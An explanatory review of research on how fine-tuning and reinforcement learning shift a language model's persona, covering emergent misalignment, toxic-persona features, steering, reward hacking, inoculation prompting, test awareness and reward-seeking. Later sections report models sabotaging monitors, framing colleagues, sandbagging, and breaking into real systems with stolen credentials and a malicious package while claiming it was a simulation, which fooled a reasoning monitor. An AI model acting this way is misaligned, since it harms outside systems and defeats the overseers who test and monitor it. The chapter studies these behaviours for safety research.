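When training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model broadly hostile, features that represent unsavory characters become more active. Strengthening these features in an ordinary model produces similar hostility, and suppressing them during fine-tuning mostly prevents it. Fine-tuning therefore changes a model's character partly through these features, though longer training can also change it in other ways. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it is less clear how far these findings apply to outcome-based reinforcement learning.

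### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the insecure-code experiments described earlier, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and named the effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight unrelated questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Rates from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

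Training on the same code did little harm when the prompts asked for it, for example for a security course, so the model seems to learn from what the code implies about its author. This contrast doesn't always appear in smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the educational version. Only a measurement of the first training step showed the expected difference, with insecure code pushing the model about 7% harder toward misaligned answers.

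### How researchers find persona features

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for directions that correspond to a recognizable concept, such as sarcasm.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without a list of concepts to start from. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

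$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $z_k$ is how active that feature is on the current token, and $b$ is a constant. For any one token, almost all the $z_k$ are zero, which encourages each feature to represent one recognizable thing. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

A persona vector starts from a trait that someone has chosen. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, explains the method, which comes from Chen and colleagues (2025). A language model writes pairs of instructions, one meant to bring out a trait such as flattery and one meant to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases:

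$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait shown}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait suppressed})$$

Both kinds of direction allow steering, in which researchers change the activations while the model is writing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. But the effect can depend on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests 36 vectors and finds that the model shows the traits much more weakly when summarizing or writing emails than in the setting the vectors came from.

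### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that many kinds of bad training data have the same effect as insecure code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields, and slightly more so when the errors were subtle. The researchers tested the model on 44 prompts and counted as misaligned only answers that were malicious, illegal or unethical. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model's first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank.

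To find out what had changed inside the model, they proceeded in four steps:

1. train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text;
2. compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most;
3. steer with each of these, and keep the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment;
4. read the text on which each of the ten was most active.

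*Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the most powerful of the ten features the "toxic persona". This feature responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime German airmen joking about attacks on crowds, a scheming character in fan fiction and a man boasting about how he seduces women. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

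Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering misaligned models away from it almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal advice. The increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. This activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

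The toxic persona does not explain all of the misaligned models' behavior. Steering toward it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering toward a satire feature did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the pattern produced by steering with any single feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similarly varied features in four open models, including features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

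A little training reversed most of the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to almost zero in a model misaligned by insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining in another field may mainly suppress the broad misalignment. Rapid recovery can also be an artifact of answer length, as it was in the experiment by Rao and colleagues.

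### Rewarding wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether scoring each attempt could cause the same change without written examples of bad answers. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment increased during training and became significant in many of these fields. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. This fits the earlier calculation that about ten bits are enough to pick one character from a thousand.

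The starting model also mattered. During reinforcement learning, a version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the standard version, although safety training had made little difference when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on written answers. If a model rarely writes harmful answers, reinforcement learning has fewer of them to reward.

The sparse autoencoder was built for GPT-4o, so the evidence of a persona in the o3-mini runs comes from the model's written reasoning. The original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After being rewarded for wrong answers, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or characters from well-known jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). This suggests a change of persona, but a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer. The grader also rewarded bad answers on purpose, which ordinary outcome rewards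 do only by mistake.

### The Assistant axis before post-training

If fine-tuning strengthens characters that a model already knows, the features for those characters should exist before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of the helpful assistant. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

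Between 4 and 19 directions explained 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's default behavior was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all roles.

Two experiments suggest that much of this structure comes from pretraining. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed role-play written by the post-trained version, its activations varied along nearly the same main directions. Lu and colleagues also used the Assistant axis from post-trained models to steer base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described themselves more often as helpful professionals, such as therapists, and less often as people with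 a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis is mainly inherited from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

Post-training seems to keep models near this end of the axis only loosely. Instructions to play a harmful character led to harmful answers 65–89% of the time, and steering toward the Assistant made such answers much less common. Models also drifted away from the Assistant in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature, but stayed close to it in coding and writing tasks. Lu and colleagues could limit the drift by setting a minimum, τ, for the component of the activations along the axis $v$ (scaled to length 1):

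$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the component to τ when it falls below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This cut harmful answers to the role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability benchmarks.

However, a model's position on the axis only moderately predicts its behavior. The correlation between position and harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

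### Predicting and limiting a shift during training

Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to track changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. They found that the more fine-tuning moved a model along the vector for a trait, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards. They could also flag risky data before training on it by estimating how far it would push the model along the vector.

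Preventative steering limits a shift toward an unwanted trait by adding that trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

An independent test suggests that preventative persona steering works only partly. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged flattery or made-up facts. This raised the rate of the encouraged trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength tested, the rate was still 70–95% for made-up facts and 28–76% for flattery.

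The vector for made-up facts had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on made-up facts had left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complying with 72% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, and preventative steering reduced this to 4%. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern was similar in the other two models. A direction extracted for one trait can thus affect others.

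Steering the opposite way during training can make misalignment worse. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), with only one run per condition, in which subtracting a persona direction throughout fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Preventative steering relies on the same kind of compensation.

### Removing the features during training

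A feature that rises along with misalignment might be a by-product of it. Steering shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers, but fine-tuning might still produce them another way. A stronger test is to remove the feature during fine-tuning and see whether the model still becomes broadly misaligned.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf combined the differences from four unrelated fields into a small set of directions, the persona subspace.

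| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Stop certain weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning | 0.0% | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, cut misalignment by about a third. The subspace therefore seems more important for forming the broad behavior than for expressing it. Attempts to edit the subspace out of the fine-tuned model's weights failed, perhaps because the edits changed the wrong weights.

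The main weakness of this experiment is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Its score for learning to give such advice fell from 0.90 to 0. Nadaf points out that a reckless adviser in one field may already be an instance of the same bad character. The result could mean that the subspace carries the broad change, or that a model without it can't give bad advice at all.

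### Learning the narrow behavior alone

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, avoided this problem with a more selective method. Using a sparse autoencoder and steering tests, they chose 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reverse misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice with an added penalty whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction. For a feature that becomes more active with misalignment, the penalty is

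$$\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\ z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

The constant λ sets its strength. For a feature that becomes less active, the sign of the difference is reversed.

Penalizing features chosen from a model trained on bad financial advice reduced broad misalignment by 93% on average across six fields. The models still learned the narrow task almost as well, with a relative drop of about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features did not have this effect, and penalizing the features that had changed most worked less well. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that persona-like features carry the broad change, because the models could still learn to give bad advice.

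When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, though, misalignment gradually returned, even when they froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalized layer removed the misalignment again, so the cause lay at or before that layer. There they found features outside the original 20 that could also steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Reinforcement-learning runs often last thousands of steps, so blocking a fixed set of features would probably be less reliable in those runs than in a short round of fine-tuning.

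Without such a penalty, the broad change may be easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that making a model misaligned only on the training task is harder than making it misaligned in general.

### Objections from the training data

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They took 822 chatbot prompts that allowed for an evil answer and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told models to act evil, the relationship was inconsistent, with a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another.

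Changing the format of the training data but not its content, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, also roughly halved misalignment on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions associated with misalignment after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

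These results are strong evidence against a single misalignment feature that works the same way everywhere, but weaker evidence against persona features in general. Wang and colleagues had already found several features, which different datasets activated to different degrees, and a model could adopt a character more readily in situations that resemble its training. The results do suggest caution about some signs of a shared mechanism. Nadaf found that three misaligned models had moved in almost the same direction, but all three were trained on advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports, so Li and colleagues would also expect them to move in similar directions.

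Another possibility is that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as before whenever it plays an assigned persona. If the default assistant still became harmful, that would suggest fine-tuning can change which character the assistant resembles without generally blurring the differences between characters.

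### Are reused features just the easiest to find?

The methods are biased toward features that existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pretraining text, so its dictionary contains directions useful for describing the model's activations on that text. If fine-tuning had created an entirely new direction, the autoencoder could only have represented it as a mixture of old ones or missed it. Persona vectors have a similar limitation, because researchers have to name a trait before they can look for it.

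A persona vector can also match a change from fine-tuning much better than chance and still leave most of that change unexplained. In a model with 5,120 activations per layer, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude. If fine-tuning shifted the activations in a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to a persona vector, that would be about 20 times the chance level, but the vector would account for only $0.3^2$, or 9%, of the squared length of the shift.

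Wang and colleagues partly addressed this worry by repeating the search without the misalignment test. When they looked only at which features became more active on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. The experiments that block features are also harder to dismiss, because penalizing a feature that was merely easy to find should make little difference. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for and fine-tuning was so short that the model's representations probably changed little. They expect that longer training might require other tools.

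It is also uncertain how many of these features come from pretraining. Nadaf extracted the persona subspace from a model that had already undergone post-training, which might have created or reshaped it. The Assistant axis and the pretraining text that activates the toxic persona are better evidence that persona features form during pretraining.

### Outcome rewards and assigned personas

Ordinary outcome rewards might affect personas differently, because they favor whatever manner of working produces correct answers. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive this from the earlier formula for reward with a KL penalty. Suppose a model answers problem $x$ in one of several styles $s$, and let $\mu(s,x)$ be its chance of a correct answer in that style. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best new probability of the style is

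$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\left[1 + \left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)\mu(s,x)\right]$$

When β is very small, this simply multiplies each style's probability by its success rate. If a patient tutor and a sarcastic know-it-all are equally likely at first, and succeed 80% and 40% of the time, the tutor becomes twice as likely as the know-it-all. A style disappears only if it almost never succeeds. (As *Echo Chamber* showed for answer formats, real training can eliminate styles that this formula would keep.)

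Oh and colleagues then trained versions of one model with different methods. They measured each version's accuracy on MATH-500 under 16 assigned personas, such as a scientist or a kindergartener, and separately scored how consistently it stayed in character during role-play.

| Training | MATH-500, worst persona | MATH-500, best persona | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
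| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.3% | 37.2% | 2.53 |
| Outcome rewards | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| Outcome rewards, with personas assigned during training | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Outcome rewards made the model's accuracy slightly less dependent on the persona and weakened its role-play a little. Supervised fine-tuning weakened role-play much more, so the decline isn't specific to outcome rewards. These behavioral measurements don't show which internal features changed.

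Oh and colleagues also compared how convincingly published models played a kindergartener. A judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Qwen3-32B, which had been trained with outcome rewards, in 50% of comparisons and preferred Qwen3-32B in 33%. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so the controlled experiment is more informative. In that experiment, assigning varied personas during training raised the role-play score above its starting value, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The effect of outcome rewards on the range of characters a model can play therefore depends partly on which characters the training prompts assign.

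## When outcome rewards change a model's character

Rewarding a model for cheating on coding tasks can make it misbehave in situations unrelated to code. This effect varies widely between models and may depend on whether the training prompts permitted the cheating. Outcome rewards can also make a model reason more about how graders will judge its work, as OpenAI found in a run where the model seldom cheated successfully. This makes the model harder to test, because it may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

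### The reward-hacking experiment

Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded o3-mini for bad answers. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studies a more natural case, in which the grader checks for working code but has loopholes. They gave a model knowledge of the loopholes and trained it with reinforcement learning in Anthropic's own coding environments. Once the model learned to exploit the loopholes, it also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

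Outsiders can't repeat this exactly, because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or the details of its training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. For the Olmo models, one version worked as follows:

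1. fine-tune a base model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that describe three ways to make a program appear to pass its tests;
2. train it on 100,000 ordinary examples so that it can follow instructions and call tools;
3. run reinforcement learning on programming-contest problems whose tests are open to all three exploits;
4. test the model on questions and scenarios that have nothing to do with those problems.

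The other version skipped the documents. A system prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them.

The documents mostly taught the models about the exploits and did little to make them use them. When asked about reward hacking in general, the models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25–30% of answers, up from 0–7% before. But when the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the models used them very rarely, and the original models never did. With reinforcement learning, both Olmo models came to use the exploits reliably without a description, while the GPT-OSS models learned to cheat only when the prompt included one.

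The table gives the share of misaligned answers after reinforcement learning. The prompt rows show some of the most misaligned runs, and the document rows show both runs for each model.

| Model and source of its knowledge | Average of six tests | Undermining a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 4% and 10% | 65% and 39% |
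| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 9% and 15% | 25% and 15% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |

The misbehavior was uneven across tests. In the run with the highest average, the colleague test alone accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. On the open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiments, only 1.2–3.5% of these models' answers were misaligned. Models that learned to cheat therefore misbehaved seriously in particular scenarios but showed little hostility in ordinary conversation. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the average rose by only about 4 points and misalignment on the open-ended questions barely changed, so models like these may be less prone to broad misalignment than GPT-4o, whatever the training method.

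Some of the change may have causes other than cheating. Olmo 7B became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers disabled the exploits and left the rest of the reinforcement learning unchanged. Olmo 32B's misalignment scores were lower, but they are better evidence that cheating matters because they were significantly higher than those of its comparison run. Training on documents about the exploits also made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. In a set of runs that accidentally combined documents and prompts, misalignment rose in three of the models but fell in GPT-OSS 120B. Learning to cheat can change a model's other behavior, but it doesn't do so consistently in open models.

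The KL penalty may be one reason for the inconsistency. With a higher penalty, the Olmo models more often worked toward an honest solution in their written reasoning and then submitted an exploit. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats without reasoning about it may have memorized the trick, which could have less effect on its character. The mismatch between reasoning and code may come from the penalty's formula. Reasoning usually takes up many more tokens than the exploit, so a model can earn the reward with a smaller penalty by changing only the final code. But the comparison rests on very few runs.

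### What a rewarded act implies about the actor

Marks and colleagues suggest that training is evidence about which character the assistant is. If so, rewarding a model for cheating should make it more like a character who cheats. The same applies to traits with no moral content. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century.

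On this account, a developer can change what a model learns from a behavior by changing the prompt. In inoculation prompting, which Wichers et al. and Tan et al. described in 2025, the developer tells the model during training that an unwanted behavior is permitted. The model still learns the behavior, but the behavior no longer implies a dishonest character, because it was permitted.

Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. For an exploit that earns reward, the odds that the assistant is a cheat change as follows:

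$$\frac{P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{exploit})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{exploit})} = \frac{P(\text{cheat})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{cheat})}{P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose that the starting model gives the cheat a probability of 1%. Without permission, a cheat uses the exploit half the time and an honest assistant 1% of the time. A single exploit then multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability of the cheat to 34%. If the prompt permits the exploit, a cheat might use it 60% of the time and an honest assistant 50%. The odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the probability of the cheat is still about 1.2%. (A real update to a network's weights is much smaller and doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.)

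The reward is the same in both cases, but the pretrained model associates the act with different kinds of characters, so reward alone does not determine how the behavior generalizes. If a model had learned from text that reward hacking is a harmless game among programmers, the same training should do less damage. The invented documents in Golechha and colleagues' main experiment neither stressed nor played down a link between reward hacking and misalignment.

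Inoculation worked more clearly in Anthropic's experiment than in the attempt to reproduce it. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different endings to the system prompt, including ones that forbade hacking, permitted it or asked for it. The model learned to hack under all six, and fastest when asked to. But misalignment on the monitor and colleague tests was highest with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Marks and colleagues' account predicts. Golechha and colleagues ran each ending only once, with a fairly high KL penalty that may have weakened the effect, so this is limited evidence against the method.

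Another comparison also fits the account poorly. A model that hacks after a prompt told it not to is disobedient as well as dishonest, so by that account the prompted version should harm its character more. But in Olmo 7B, the average was about 4% in the prompted version and at least 10% in the version with documents. The two versions started from differently trained models, though, which could explain the gap.

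Inoculation can also make a model learn the unwanted behavior faster. It is most useful for loopholes that developers can't find or close. When they know of a loophole and can close it, fixing the environment removes the reward for cheating.

### More reasoning about graders

Training on results can also change what a model reasons about. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the reasoning model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. In this work, done with the safety organization Apollo Research, "metagaming" means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. For example, a model given an impossible coding task may reason about whether hidden tests will catch a workaround.

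At the start of training, o3 mentioned in 2% of samples from alignment tests that it might be in one. By the end it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. In capability tests, the rate of such mentions stayed at zero, so the model had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test, even in a scenario where the reasoning hardly changed in length. Newer OpenAI models have shown a similar increase during training.

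The model's reasoning also depended on its incentives. In one version of a scenario, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. The model's awareness of being tested increased over training only in the first version.

This change differed from the one in the reward-hacking experiment. OpenAI found no misaligned persona in o3's reasoning like the "bad boy" of the earlier o3-mini runs, and no misaligned answers on two of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. Successful reward hacking was very rare throughout this part of training. Training can thus make a model more preoccupied with grading even when it rarely rewards cheating, and without making the model openly hostile. o3 still took misaligned actions in many of the scenarios,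 at rates that rose or remained high, but its written reasoning didn't make clear why.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects on this reasoning:

| Scenario | Metagaming: before / released o3 | Misaligned actions: before / released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% / 58.3% | not given |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% / 2.7% | 95.2% / 0.7% |
| Reason to underperform on a test | 23.5% / 54.5% | 1.7% / 10.8% |

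The log scenario looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 became honest for good reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

A method that doesn't depend on written reasoning gives similar results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's behavior follows what it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and a late training checkpoint answers "4".

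To measure the tendency, they fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership prefers } f)$$

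If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The researchers also set the grader against users and an invented EU regulation, and compared those other authorities with one another.

Across checkpoints of o3's reinforcement learning, again without safety training, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow. The gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient. In a test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs for its task. Its beliefs about the grader had little effect on its honesty early in training but a large effect late in training.

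Two checks support the method. In the first, Højmark and colleagues trained models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the measurement identified the right authority each time. In the second, they tested a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap was 86 points for one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, consistent with Redwood's judgment that it had absorbed hacking less strongly.

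Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain related evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that reads the model's activations and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the card for Claude Fable 5, that model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward, which can affect its behavior. Neither card measures whether the model would side with the grader against its developers. The detailed trends across checkpoints come mainly from one o3 training run.

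### Flawed environments and the incidents of 2026

Kaplan's December 2026 article on pretraining loss linked training environments to actual harm. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most powerful. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a secret. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake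 had left it connected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blamed a failure of operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

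In its September assessment of the incidents, Anthropic tested that explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

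The strongest evidence about flawed training comes from an experiment in which Anthropic built a simplified simulation of a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face, from an incident involving OpenAI. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. Rewarding cheating can therefore lead to much more serious misconduct. However, Anthropic designed the variant's training to encourage hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about the effect of occasional flaws in ordinary training.

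Evidence from the real training runs is weaker. In some tasks that involved operating mock websites, flaws made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by making up data, guessing passwords or using a colleague's payment card, and justified this by noting that the environment was simulated. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning, which would amount to 25,000 rollouts in a run the size of Beam's. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments.

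Mythos 5 did this in about 0.65% of episodes in the affected groups of tasks early in training and 0.14% late in training. Milder biased reasoning, such as deciding that a forbidden shortcut is acceptable because the tests won't check for it, appeared in roughly 2–4% of episodes across five models and didn't increase during training either. Anthropic therefore found no single root cause and doubts that its environments consistently encourage biased reasoning. But it suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models are more likely than others to try to leave their sandboxes. This evidence is consistent with Kaplan's statement that flawed environments contributed to the Mythos 5 incident, but it doesn't show that they were the main cause.

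Anthropic's removal of some training environments may also have mattered. The company had built environments with deliberately impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It removed the early versions from Mythos 5's training because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider set of these environments. A grading model then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

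| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Final model | 4.1 |
| Trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Biased reasoning decreased in both continuations, but more than twice as much with the added environments. These deliberately impossible tasks reward a model only for stopping, whereas accidentally impossible tasks reward it only for cheating. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen or weaken the same disposition, depending on what the grader accepts when a task can't be done.

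### Why tests may misjudge a model's character

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and a model that recognizes a test may change its behavior. Golechha and colleagues added sentences to the system prompt of one of their misaligned Olmo 32B models. Hints that the model was being tested reduced misalignment more than requests to behave well did. In the monitor scenario, every answer whose reasoning explicitly mentioned a test was aligned. The samples were small, and a model that wasn't misaligned to begin with showed no such improvement.

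Commercial models can react similarly. The news service of Upstox, an Indian brokerage, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and didn't think it was hiding important problems. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes.

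Simulated tests can also overstate how much harm a model would do in a real system. When Anthropic recreated the cybersecurity incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way, so the two newer models might do less harm in a real system than these figures suggest. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse on these grounds, because it had reasoned the same way when it was on the real internet.

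A model may behave better than usual when it thinks someone is testing its honesty, but worse when it thinks its surroundings are fake. Much reinforcement learning takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, outcome-based training could change how a model behaves in real systems by leading it to mistake them for simulations, even without changing its aims.

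Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. When one of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% without the reasoning.

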